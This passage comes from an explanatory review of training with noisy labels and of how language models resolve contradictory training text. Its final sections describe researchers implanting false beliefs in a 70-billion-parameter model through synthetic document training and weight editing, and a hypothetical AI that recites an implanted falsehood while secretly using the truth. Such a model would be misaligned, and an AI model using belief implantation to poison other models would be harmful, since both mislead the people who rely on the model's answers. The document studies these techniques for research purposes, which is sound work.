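Another problem is that the corrected loss can be negative, as in the example. If a network memorizes a recorded label, L for that label approaches zero while L for the other label grows without limit. The corrected loss subtracts a multiple of the second, so it falls towards minus infinity. Natarajan and colleagues assume a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded. *SIGUA* (2018) notes that flexible networks can therefore reach a negative total loss by overfitting.

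With more than two classes, the transition matrix T replaces the flip rate. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two corrections. One, backward correction, multiplies the list of losses for all K labels by the inverse of T, which for two classes gives the formula above. Inverting T can greatly amplify small errors when two of its rows are similar, as when people label trucks and automobiles in nearly the same way. Patrini and colleagues suggest blending T with the matrix for noise-free labels before inverting it.

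Forward correction instead uses T to convert the network's probabilities for the true class into probabilities for the recorded label. For example, a network might give an image a probability of 0.9 for truck and 0.1 for automobile. With the invented matrix for automobiles, trucks and ships from earlier, the predicted probability that the recorded label is "automobile" is 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.343. An "automobile" label on this image then gives a loss of 1.07 instead of 2.30, because the matrix gives trucks a 0.30 probability of being labeled "automobile".

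Backward correction makes the loss on noisy labels equal the loss on clean labels on average, for any network. Forward correction guarantees only that the best network is the same for noisy and clean labels, but it did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) cites its numerical stability as a reason, since it requires no matrix inversion.

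Even the exact matrix doesn't prevent memorization. For an image labeled "automobile", the forward-corrected loss is lowest when the network gives automobile a probability of 1, because automobiles receive that label more often (0.73) than trucks do (0.30). Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a network able to memorize every image therefore makes the same predictions as it would under ordinary cross-entropy. The correction helps only while the network has to give similar images similar predictions.

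### Estimating the transition matrix

In practice, T is usually unknown. A developer can estimate it by having experts check a sample of the labels, or tune the noise rate on held-out data, as Natarajan and colleagues did in their experiments.

Patrini and colleagues show how to estimate T from noisy labels alone, under two assumptions. Each class must have some "perfect examples", which are images that certainly belong to it, and the network must accurately learn how often each kind of image receives each label. For an image that is certainly a truck, the network's output is then the truck row of T: 0.30 for automobile, 0.68 for truck and 0.02 for ship. The usual way to find such an image is to take the one with the highest predicted probability for the class.

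The second assumption fails when a network has memorized its training labels. The network then gives every recorded label a probability close to 1, so the estimated matrix T is close to what it would be if the data contained no errors. Patrini and colleagues found that estimating T was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

When noise is instance-dependent, noisy labels alone can't determine each image's transition matrix T(x), as Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*. Suppose that images of a certain kind are labeled "truck" 70% of the time and "automobile" 30%. They could all be trucks with a 30% error rate, all automobiles with a 70% error rate, or a 70–30 mix with no errors. With ten classes, the labels for one kind of image supply at most nine independent frequencies, while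 its transition matrix has 90 unknown entries.

Cheng and colleagues add the assumption that similar images have similar transition matrices. Other methods assume an upper limit on the noise rate, or that errors depend on parts of an image. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) argues that such assumptions are hard to verify. The assumptions also don't necessarily expose a coherent error. If an annotator labels every poodle as a cat, all images of poodles share a transition matrix, but correctly labeled images of a rare cat breed would also share one.

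Many methods still use a single matrix. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* does too, and cites evidence that this works in practice even when the noise varies between images. However, Wei and colleagues found that forward correction does much worse with human errors than with synthetic copies of them.

### Selecting low-loss examples

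Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, so mislabeled examples tend to have higher losses for part of training. *Co-teaching* (2018) uses this difference to filter the data. It trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other to train on. A single network that chose its own examples would keep reinforcing its early mistakes, but two networks with different starting parameters make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

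Co-teaching begins with all the examples and gradually keeps fewer. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) notes that a low loss indicates a correct label only if the classifier is already fairly reliable. It finds that training each network normally until convergence, then fine-tuning the pair with co-teaching, is more stable than adjusting how quickly to drop examples. However, a longer first stage may let the networks memorize wrong labels before selection begins.

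Another option is to reduce the weight of high-loss examples instead of dropping them. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) lets training shift weight between examples to lower the total loss, within a fixed budget. In one version, an example with loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/λ), where λ depends on the budget. With cross-entropy and λ = 1, this weight equals p, the probability the model assigns to the example's given label. It cancels the 1/p in the slope of the loss, so examples are weighted just as they are under absolute error.

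Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that the right budget recovers the true labels if every image has the same noise rate and its true label is more common than any wrong one. For this version of the method, that budget is −ln(1 − r) at noise rate r, or 0.51 at 40% noise, so setting it requires knowing the noise rate. Co-teaching also needs the noise rate to decide how many examples to drop.

Selection by loss also removes rare and difficult examples. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images has 1,000 wrong labels, but 300 of the mislabeled images show trucks that look like automobiles and so have low losses. Another 300 images show trucks from above and have correct labels but high losses. Dropping the 1,000 images with the highest losses might remove 700 errors and all 300 overhead trucks. About 97% of the remaining labels would be correct, up from 90%, but the network would train on no overhead trucks.

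Mao and colleagues cite evidence that low-loss selection favors easy classes and that strict filters discard many informative images with correct labels. In *ChronoSelect*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to separate hard images from mislabeled ones using how predictions change during training. An image whose loss falls steadily counts as clean if the predictions for two altered versions of it agree, and as a boundary case if they disagree. An image whose loss doesn't fall steadily counts as mislabeled. The method then uses cross-entropy for clean images, generalized cross-entropy for boundary cases, and no labels for the rest. A rare image that the network learns slowly could still be classed as mislabeled.

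### Replacing suspect labels

Relabeling methods keep suspect images but change their labels. DivideMix, for example, sorts images into likely correct and likely wrong labels by their losses. It treats the second group as unlabeled and trains on the networks' own predictions for those images. Many related methods use a blend instead:

new label = λ × recorded label + (1 − λ) × predicted label,

where λ is the estimated chance that the recorded label is correct.

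This blend gives the prediction more weight whenever the recorded label looks unreliable, even if the prediction is no better. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, show how often both are wrong in CIFAR-100N, which has human labels. Among images whose labels the method rated as very likely correct, the prediction matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but was right only 74.7% of the time. About a quarter of these labels were therefore wrong, and the predictions repeated nearly all of the errors.

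Once a network has memorized wrong labels, its predictions are poor evidence about which labels to replace. Fan and Li added 50% symmetric noise to CIFAR-10 and checked whether a mislabeled image's internal representation was closer to the average for its recorded class or for its true class. In an early part of the network, 29.0% of mislabeled images were closer to the average for their recorded class. In the last part, which produces the predictions, 99.7% were.

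Fan and Li score the recorded label and the model's prediction separately, so that their method can give little weight to both. Mao and colleagues do the same using a small set of trusted labels. For each training image, they estimate whether giving slightly more weight to the recorded label, or to the prediction, would lower the loss on the trusted set. The trusted labels provide outside evidence against a coherent error, but only if the trusted set contains the kind of image affected.

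### How much accuracy the methods recover

Hu and Ma compared losses on CIFAR-10, using the same eight-layer network and three runs per result. Cross-entropy with clean labels scored 90.4%. The recovered share is how much of the drop from that score each loss reverses. "BEF", one of their own losses, combines their two components.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | BEF | Recovered by generalized | Recovered by BEF |
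|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise, 40% | 58.1% | 82.3% | 87.5% | 75% | 91% |
| Human errors, CIFAR-10N worst set | 61.8% | 75.3% | 82.0% | 47% | 70% |
| Class-dependent noise, 40% setting | 73.6% | 72.8% | 80.7% | none | 42% |

Both losses recover the most accuracy when the errors are independent and spread evenly, which is consistent with the constant-sum proof. They recover less when the errors come from human annotators, even at almost the same noise rate, and generalized cross-entropy recovers none when the errors follow a fixed pattern of class confusions. Some of BEF's advantage is unrelated to noise, because it also scored 1.2 points higher than cross-entropy with clean labels.

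Robust losses helped less with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100N, cross-entropy scored 49.7% with noisy labels and 71.4% with clean ones. Generalized cross-entropy scored 51.6% with noisy labels, recovering only 9% of the lost accuracy. Part of the reason is probably that it learns hard examples more slowly, since it scored only 64.6% even with clean labels. Its accuracy also declined late in training under several kinds of noise, which suggests that the network still memorized wrong labels, but more slowly.

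The gains were also small on Clothing1M, the dataset of a million shopping photographs with automatically assigned labels. Cross-entropy scored 68.0%, generalized cross-entropy 69.1% and BEF 70.0%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have left less for a robust loss to improve.

Methods that combine selection with relabeling have higher reported scores. In a table compiled by Fan and Li, DivideMix reaches 89.2% on the worst CIFAR-10N set, and the best combination, which includes their own method, reaches 93.5%. Selection without relabeling can do worse than no treatment, as co-teaching scores 62.3% and standard cross-entropy training scores 67.7%. These figures come partly from other papers and partly from new runs, so the conditions may differ.

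Such differences can be larger than the effects of the methods. On the same worst set, ordinary cross-entropy scored 61.8% in Hu and Ma's experiments, 77.7% in Wei and colleagues', and 83.3% in *Leveraging Dissimilarity Invariance as a Robust Anchor for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Fan and Li, 2026). Fan and Li's score, reached without a robust loss, is higher than BEF's in Hu and Ma's comparison. Differences in network design, training schedule and when accuracy was measured could all contribute. Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier, trained with ordinary cross-entropy on DINOv2's features, beat all of these scores, although it had the benefit of pretraining.

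## Which answer a language model learns from contradictory text

Methods for resisting wrong labels need some way to tell which labels are suspect, but a language model in pretraining usually has none. When some pages in its training text give the right answer to a question and others give a wrong one, cross-entropy pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequency of each answer, which favours the one repeated most. Experiments with deliberately contradictory text show that the answer a model learns also depends on factors such as how the errors relate to one another, the style of the text, and how often its source has agreed with other texts.

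### Random errors against correct solutions

Krestnikov's main training text contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem has one correct solution and one wrong one, so frequency does not favor either one. The models learned from this text alone, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics. They were similar in design to GPT-2, processed text one character at a time, and had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters.

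When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model had a correct share of 59.0%, compared with 50% for frequency matching. The correct share counts every error the generator could have made. The model behaved as if correct solutions were about 1.4 times as common as wrong ones. In a second text, each problem appeared with a correct or a wrong solution, but not both. The table shows the correct share for both texts.

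| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions to each problem | Random errors, one solution to each problem | One false rule per problem type, one solution to each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Below 86 million parameters, the two texts differ on random errors. A small model can score below 50% because it has not learned the mathematics, so the low scores don't show that it is more likely to choose errors. Larger models with the newer Qwen3 design, from 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, scored 54.5% to 56.8% on problems they had not seen. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2% on the same test, so the preference may depend partly on the network's design.

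Cross-entropy does not reward this preference. When right and wrong solutions are equally common, splitting probability evenly between them gives the lowest loss, whether the errors are random or systematic. But a 59–41 split raises the average loss from this division only from 0.693 to 0.710, so training puts little pressure on a model to remove the preference.

The measure could also create part of the tilt. If a model gives some probability to errors that the generator never makes, the correct share excludes them and is too high. Krestnikov took the same measurement on models trained without errors, but acknowledges that this cannot rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

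The preference for correct solutions persists when wrong ones outnumber them. At 86 million parameters, the share of correct answers was 44.9% with two different random errors for each correct solution, and 36.1% with four. Matching the frequencies in the training data would give 33.3% and 20%.

Random errors also help the correct answer even if the model has no preference for it. As with symmetric noise in image classification, they divide the half of the probability that goes to wrong answers among many different ones, so the correct answer can be the most probable. Krestnikov had the models with 86 million parameters write out solutions, always choosing the most probable next character. Those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a single false rule per problem type.

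### A single false rule

When every wrong solution to a type of problem instead follows one false rule, the preference for correct solutions disappears. The model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 50.1% of the time, and the larger Qwen3 models did so between 49.3% and 50.7% of the time. If a model has seen no other mathematics, training does not favor the true rule, because each rule predicts its half of the text equally well.

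The more frequent answer then usually becomes the more probable one. In models with 3.5 million parameters, the false answer was more probable in 72% of pairs when wrong solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. Pair accuracy is a sound measure here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. The other 28% of pairs in the 60% condition are weak evidence that the models resist the false rule. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would rank the false answer first in every pair, but small models estimate the frequencies imperfectly.

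One false rule gave a different result. In separate tests, a fixed rule produced the wrong answers using a stored list of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. With a single constant, each problem has only one wrong answer, as in the other coherent tests, but the correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and about 63% at the two smallest sizes. Krestnikov leaves open which property of a rule causes the difference.

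Random errors allow more possible wrong answers than a single false rule does, and a model cannot predict which one will appear. Krestnikov designed a "learnable selector" test to isolate predictability. The wrong answer to each problem was the correct product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten numbers. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem selected the offset. If the table listed 4 for the digit 7, the wrong answer to 27 × 12 would be 328 instead of 324. A model can learn this pattern and predict the error.

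Harder versions use the sum of two or three last digits to select the offset. Another version uses all the numbers in the problem and a wider range of offsets, and no model learned to predict the offset. In each case, frequency matching gives a share of 50% to 51.3%.

| What determines the wrong answer | Did the models learn to predict it? | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.1 billion parameters |
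|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| All the numbers in the problem | No | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| Three last digits | Barely | 48.8% | not tested |
| Two last digits | Barely | 49.2% | not tested |
| One last digit | Partly | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule | Yes | 49.9% | 49.3% |

Krestnikov concludes that predictability affects the correct share, but the evidence is mixed. Models hardly learned to predict the choice based on three last digits, yet their correct share stayed near 49% instead of rising to 55%. That version had only ten offsets to choose from, while the two versions at the top of the table had more, so the number of possible errors may also matter. The texts also contained different problems, so some models may have learned the mathematics better than others.

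The model still gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the wrong answer determined by the digit. More than half of the wrong-answer probability went to other errors, which the text would never have paired with that problem. The 43.4% therefore does not show that the model came to prefer the false system, since it may only have become less sure of the correct answer.

### The withdrawn claims about compression

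Cross-entropy measures how compactly a model could encode its training text, so training a language model resembles compressing that text. A few correct rules can be described briefly, while thousands of unrelated errors must be listed one by one. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, the March 2026 version of Krestnikov's paper, argued from this that models favor whichever system of answers compresses better. If so, the preference for correct answers should grow as the false system takes longer to describe.

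The latest version of the paper withdraws that claim. Raising the number of randomly assigned false rules per problem type from one to ten lifted pair accuracy from 47% to 90%, but the correct answer's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Lengthening the list of stored constants from 1 to 64 gave a similar result in models with 86 million parameters. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the wrong answer that the text used, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every possible wrong answer. The models had become worse at guessing which wrong answer would appear, which raised their pairwise scores without making the correct answer more likely.

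Krestnikov withdrew two other claims. One was that models of every size prefer correct answers, which the correct share does not support. The other was that coherent errors push accuracy below chance. That drop turned out to occur because the solutions with coherent errors were slightly shorter.

The March version also reported that models preferred the correct solution in 66.7% of pairs when only a tenth of the solutions were correct. The latest version no longer treats such figures as evidence of a preference. They are pair accuracies for models with 3.5 million parameters. Measured by the correct share, these models show no preference even when right and wrong solutions are equally common.

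Compression may explain the difference between random errors and a single rule, but Krestnikov has not measured it directly. The largest model tested also had only 3.1 billion parameters. Models above one billion parameters had only two training runs per condition, and each run covered less than half of its text.

### Formal and well-spelled text

Krestnikov's right and wrong solutions look alike, but real pages differ in ways that could help a model choose between them. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Each version appeared in five texts, with one style for the first version and another for the second. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on all the texts and checked which version it assigned a higher probability.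 Because the two versions were equally common, favoring one style's version 50% of the time means the model has no preference between the styles.

The model favored newspaper style over the style of novels in 63.9% of comparisons and over social media in 60.7%. It favored scientific reports by similar margins, and showed no preference between them and newspapers. It favored correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5% of comparisons. Results differed widely between types of fact. The model favored newspapers over novels in 80.1% of comparisons for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers.

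Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel to check whether the model simply favored text that resembled the test sentences. It still favored the newspapers' answer 64.8% of the time. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models showed the same preferences more weakly.

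Li and colleagues propose that models learn to favor features that mark text as consistent with the rest of the training data. They tested this with two groups of invented newspapers, A and B, that contradicted each other about every person. For some people, extra texts in a neutral style supported one side's version, in proportions of up to nine to one in favor of A. For the others, the model saw only one text from each side.

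When support was evenly split, the model favored neither version for this second group of people. As support shifted towards A, the model increasingly favored A for them too, although no other text backed either version. It had learned something about the newspaper and applied it to new claims. The same happened when the only cue was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model was not just reacting to a familiar name.

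The preference for formal style was just as changeable. It disappeared when Li and colleagues gave newspapers and novels equal support, and it reversed when nine out of ten supporting texts agreed with the novels. All of these experiments fine-tuned models on invented biographies, so they don't prove that pretrained models acquired their preference for formal text in the same way. They do show that a model can learn to prefer any source that other texts appear to confirm, whether or not it is formal.

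### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) separated learning about a source from learning what it says. They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases and tagged statements about the aliases with one of two random strings. The model, a Pythia network with 2.8 billion parameters, could learn what the tags meant only from the training data.

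The first stage of training mixed definitions with questions and answers. A definition with the reliable tag might state that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and the answer to a separate question about what xyz did would be "queen". A definition with the unreliable tag might state that "abc" is Socrates, but the answers about abc would fit someone else, such as a person who lived in the United Kingdom. Therefore, only definitions with the reliable tag helped the model predict answers.

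The second stage introduced new people and new aliases through definitions alone, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the two kinds of definition differently, because there were no questions to answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more accurately about those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. This time the expected answers agreed with every definition, so a model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both groups. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

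The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition almost equally well, but it used one kind more than the other to answer questions. The loss on a document therefore doesn't show whether a model will treat the document's content as true.

A tag could even outweigh the evidence about a particular alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often each tag matched the truth in the first stage. When the tags carried no information, how much the model absorbed a definition depended on whether it fitted the answers the model had seen. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, so a model can learn errors from a source that is usually right.

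One proposed mechanism concerns the direction of training steps. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_q the gradient on a related question. A small step of size η that lowers the loss on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η g_d · g_q.

If the gradients for a definition and its answer point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment before the model had trained on the second-stage definitions, and found that it was stronger for definitions with the reliable tag. The first stage had apparently changed the model so that the same kind of training step had different effects depending on the tag.

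Alternatively, the model might store both kinds of definition and retrieve only the reliable ones. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity during a question could not predict which tag had accompanied the alias. The model therefore probably doesn't look up a stored mark of reliability before answering, although it may still retrieve the two kinds of definition differently.

The effect became noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters, and it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. It weakened with larger batches and almost vanished in full-batch training, but accuracy in general also fell. When asked directly about names, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain this result. They also reproduced the effect in a small language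 model trained from scratch and in an image network, but not with the kind of data that real language models learn from.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as a form of inference to the best explanation, in which a source's reliability explains why some of its statements matched the answers. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found another cue that a model could use. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on six similar datasets, one after another. A simple classifier could then tell from the model's internal activity whether it had learned about a name early or late, with about 90% accuracy. Such a signal could help a model answer that Matt Garman, rather than Andy Jassy, is the current head of Amazon Web Services. *Fresh in memory* does not show that models use the signal to settle conflicts.

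The source of a statement also affects which answer a model gives when the conflicting statements are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference. The influence of style is less clear here. Liu and Roth cite a study in which models choosing between web pages on controversial questions relied mainly on relevance and often ignored a neutral tone or scientific references.

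Describing a source as unreliable may not be enough to stop a model from believing it. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that models absorbed false claims even from documents presented as coming from a debunked conspiracy website, according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. In informal tests described in the forum post *gabeorosan's shortform*, naming a known fiction author as the source lowered belief more than plainly stating that the document was false. A model may respond better to the kinds of cue that accompanied unreliable text in pretraining.

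### Where the network settles a conflict

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the point inside a network at which two learned answers compete. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of them had a second biography that differed only in the university or the employer. The researchers trained four pretrained models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on all the biographies, and trained a copy of each model without the second biographies.

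The conflicted models favored neither biography overall. Each gave the second biography's answer for about half of the 1,000 people, which is consistent with frequency matching.

Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to read the answer each layer would give. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflicted model and its twin became more certain at the same pace through the middle of the network. From layer 40, the twin became almost completely certain, while the conflicted model began to spread its probability over competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last layers. Du and colleagues' addition models also overwrote the correct digit in late layers, although they were much smaller and their conflict came from memorized errors instead of two equally common answers.

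To test whether these layers cause the choice, Pham and colleagues copied activity from the twin into the conflicted model while it answered, and counted how often this switched the answer from the second biography to the first. They also tried a narrower method, amplifying the 30 attention heads that contribute most to the desired answer. For comparison, they repeated the tests on real subjects from DynamicQA, the dataset of static, changing and disputed facts.

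| Model | Best single layer, fictional people | Best single layer, real subjects | Amplified heads, fictional people | Amplified heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Both methods in the table worked less well on real subjects than on fictional people in every model. A third method, which switches off the 30 heads that contribute most to the unwanted answer, did worse on real subjects in two models and slightly better in the other two. Success rates may have been lower partly because fewer heads supported only one of the two answers. In OPT-2.7B, an average of about 14 of the selected heads supported only one answer for each fictional person, compared with 7 for each real subject. The real subjects and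 many of the possible answers had already appeared in the pretraining data, so the models' knowledge of them was more entangled.

Even the experiments with real subjects only partly test natural conflicts, because Pham and colleagues created the contradictions themselves. They replaced a fact in some passages with a false alternative and trained the models on both versions. Conflicts that build up over trillions of tokens of pretraining could be even harder to isolate.

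Pham and colleagues found no evidence of a dedicated mechanism for resolving conflicts. Attention heads that mattered in at least half of the fictional cases switched only 5% to 52% of answers about fictional subjects and 3% to 29% of answers about real ones. They suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each answer and the stronger signal determines the output. However, their search was coarse, and they intervened only on attention, leaving out the layers that earlier research links to stored facts.

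If this account is right, a model trained on contradictory text keeps both answers available instead of working out which claim is true, and rewording the question could make the other answer more likely. Liu and Roth report a related inconsistency, in which models answer the same question differently in different languages.

### How far mixed text favors the truth

The claim that training on mixed text favors the truth assumes that a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Krestnikov's results support this claim when the errors vary, although the preference for truth is modest and the models were trained only on formal mathematics. The results give little support when the errors follow a rule. Much real misinformation is of this second kind, since a popular myth or a copied mistake gives the same wrong answer every time.

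Cues about style and source favor claims that agree with other texts, so they don't close this gap. They help a model learn the true answer when most texts on a subject are right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could also gain credibility from other texts that seem to confirm them.

A model can also learn to tell true from false without becoming more truthful. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear together. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so this is only indirect evidence about false claims. If false statements do cluster, a model that recognizes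 one can better predict the next.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both true, with probability ρ, or both random. When there are many possible wrong answers, knowing which kind of pair it is reading lowers a model's loss on the second statement by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The gain is 0.69 if half the pairs are true and 0.056 if 99% are, and even the smaller gain was enough for the networks to learn to tell true statements from false ones. They memorized the correct facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, they began to represent true and false statements differently, and they then used this difference to lower the probability of the correct answer whenever the first statement was false.

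Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, responded in a similar way. After two false sentences, it assigned the correct answer in a third sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting its internal activity in the direction that separates true from false statements raised that probability again. The model thus had information about truth, but by default it used that information to continue a run of falsehoods. In the small transformers, "truth" meant only the most common answer in the training text, so a falsehood would have counted as true if it were the most common answer.

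A false system can do as well as the correct one even when its parts contradict each other. Krestnikov tested a pair of rules under which every sum is one too high and every difference two too low, so that subtracting a number no longer undoes adding it. Models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct solution in only 49.0% of pairs. Each false rule was easy to predict by itself, and nothing in the text required the two to agree.

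When Krestnikov built checks from other areas of mathematics into the problems with false rules, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51% to 61% at 86 million. Krestnikov has not measured the correct share for these models, so the gain could be another artifact of pair accuracy. If it is real, a model is less likely to learn a coherent falsehood when the training text connects that falsehood to facts that conflict with it.

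## What happens when a model is trained on a claim that contradicts what it knows

Krestnikov's models had learned no mathematics before training, so a false rule could conflict only with other text in the training set. A pretrained language model, however, has already learned something about the subject of almost any false claim. An implanted claim is a false statement that researchers train a model to treat as true. The model might extend the error to related questions until its answers contradict one another, or keep it as an isolated exception. It might also contradict or abandon the claim because of other things it has learned, in which case the claim is self-undermining.

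### The 222 + 222 argument

In 2022, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect an AI disaster. In the discussion that followed, he recalled an earlier question about why it would be hard to make an artificial general intelligence that believed 222 + 222 = 555. The readers' answers combine into an argument with four premises.

Accepting one false sum affects the rest of arithmetic. If a model learns that 222 + 222 = 555 but keeps the ordinary rules, the sum is both 444 and 555, so 444 = 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number then makes that number equal to zero.

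The argument also depends on the AI learning from evidence. If it combines two boxes of 222 screws and counts 444, the process that corrects its other mistakes will also tend to correct its false belief about the sum. The developers would have to protect the belief from that process, and also keep the process from undoing the protection.

A further premise is that a capable AI looks for general rules and checks them against one another. It would notice that 111 + 111 = 222 and that four 111s make 444, neither of which fits with 555.

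An AI trained to say that 222 + 222 = 555 still needs correct arithmetic. If the developers block every correction, it can reach the right answer indirectly, for example by multiplying both numbers by four, adding them to get 1776, and dividing by four to get 444. It could also answer "555" to that exact question and use 444 in its plans. On this argument, a capable reasoner either corrects the false sum or recites it without using it.

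One logical objection is that an operation matching addition everywhere except at 222 + 222 is awkward but not contradictory, as long as the AI gives up the ordinary rules for that one case.

The more practical objection is that the premises describe an AI that checks its beliefs against one another, which cross-entropy training doesn't require. Present networks can store isolated exceptions. Du and colleagues' small transformers, for example, memorized wrong sums and still added new numbers almost perfectly. But such an exception may apply only to one string of digits, and not to "two hundred and twenty-two" or to Alice and Bob having 222 apples each. The dispute therefore depends on how widely a model applies an implanted claim and whether it keeps the claim when challenged, both of which researchers can measure.

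### Belief depth and training on synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The claims fell into four groups by how strongly they contradicted what the model knew. The researchers define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It covers how much the model uses the claim in related questions, how well the claim withstands challenge, and how the model represents it internally.

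| Group | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

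The cutoff is the date at which the model's training data end.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model applies a claim it was trained on to related questions by setting tasks whose answers depend on the claim indirectly. For the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

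The tests of resistance challenged the claim more directly. In one, the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In a second, it was asked to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, another language model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out the contradictions it caused.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a claim. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive instructions and kept the one that worked best. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the stored link between a subject and an object, for example replacing 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes. They split each claim and its background into single sentences to fit this format.

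In the third method, synthetic document training, the researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific ideas for each type. It writes the documents and revises them once. In the main experiments, the researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the target model to predict the text, as in pretraining. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

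### Which claims take hold

Direct weight editing did badly on every part of belief depth. It often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others unchanged, and rewriting each sentence in many more ways did not reliably help. Prompted models used most claims in related tasks but often dropped them when challenged. Document training did well for most claims, both in related tasks and under challenge. In the debates, the trained models often defended the claims with details from the invented background.

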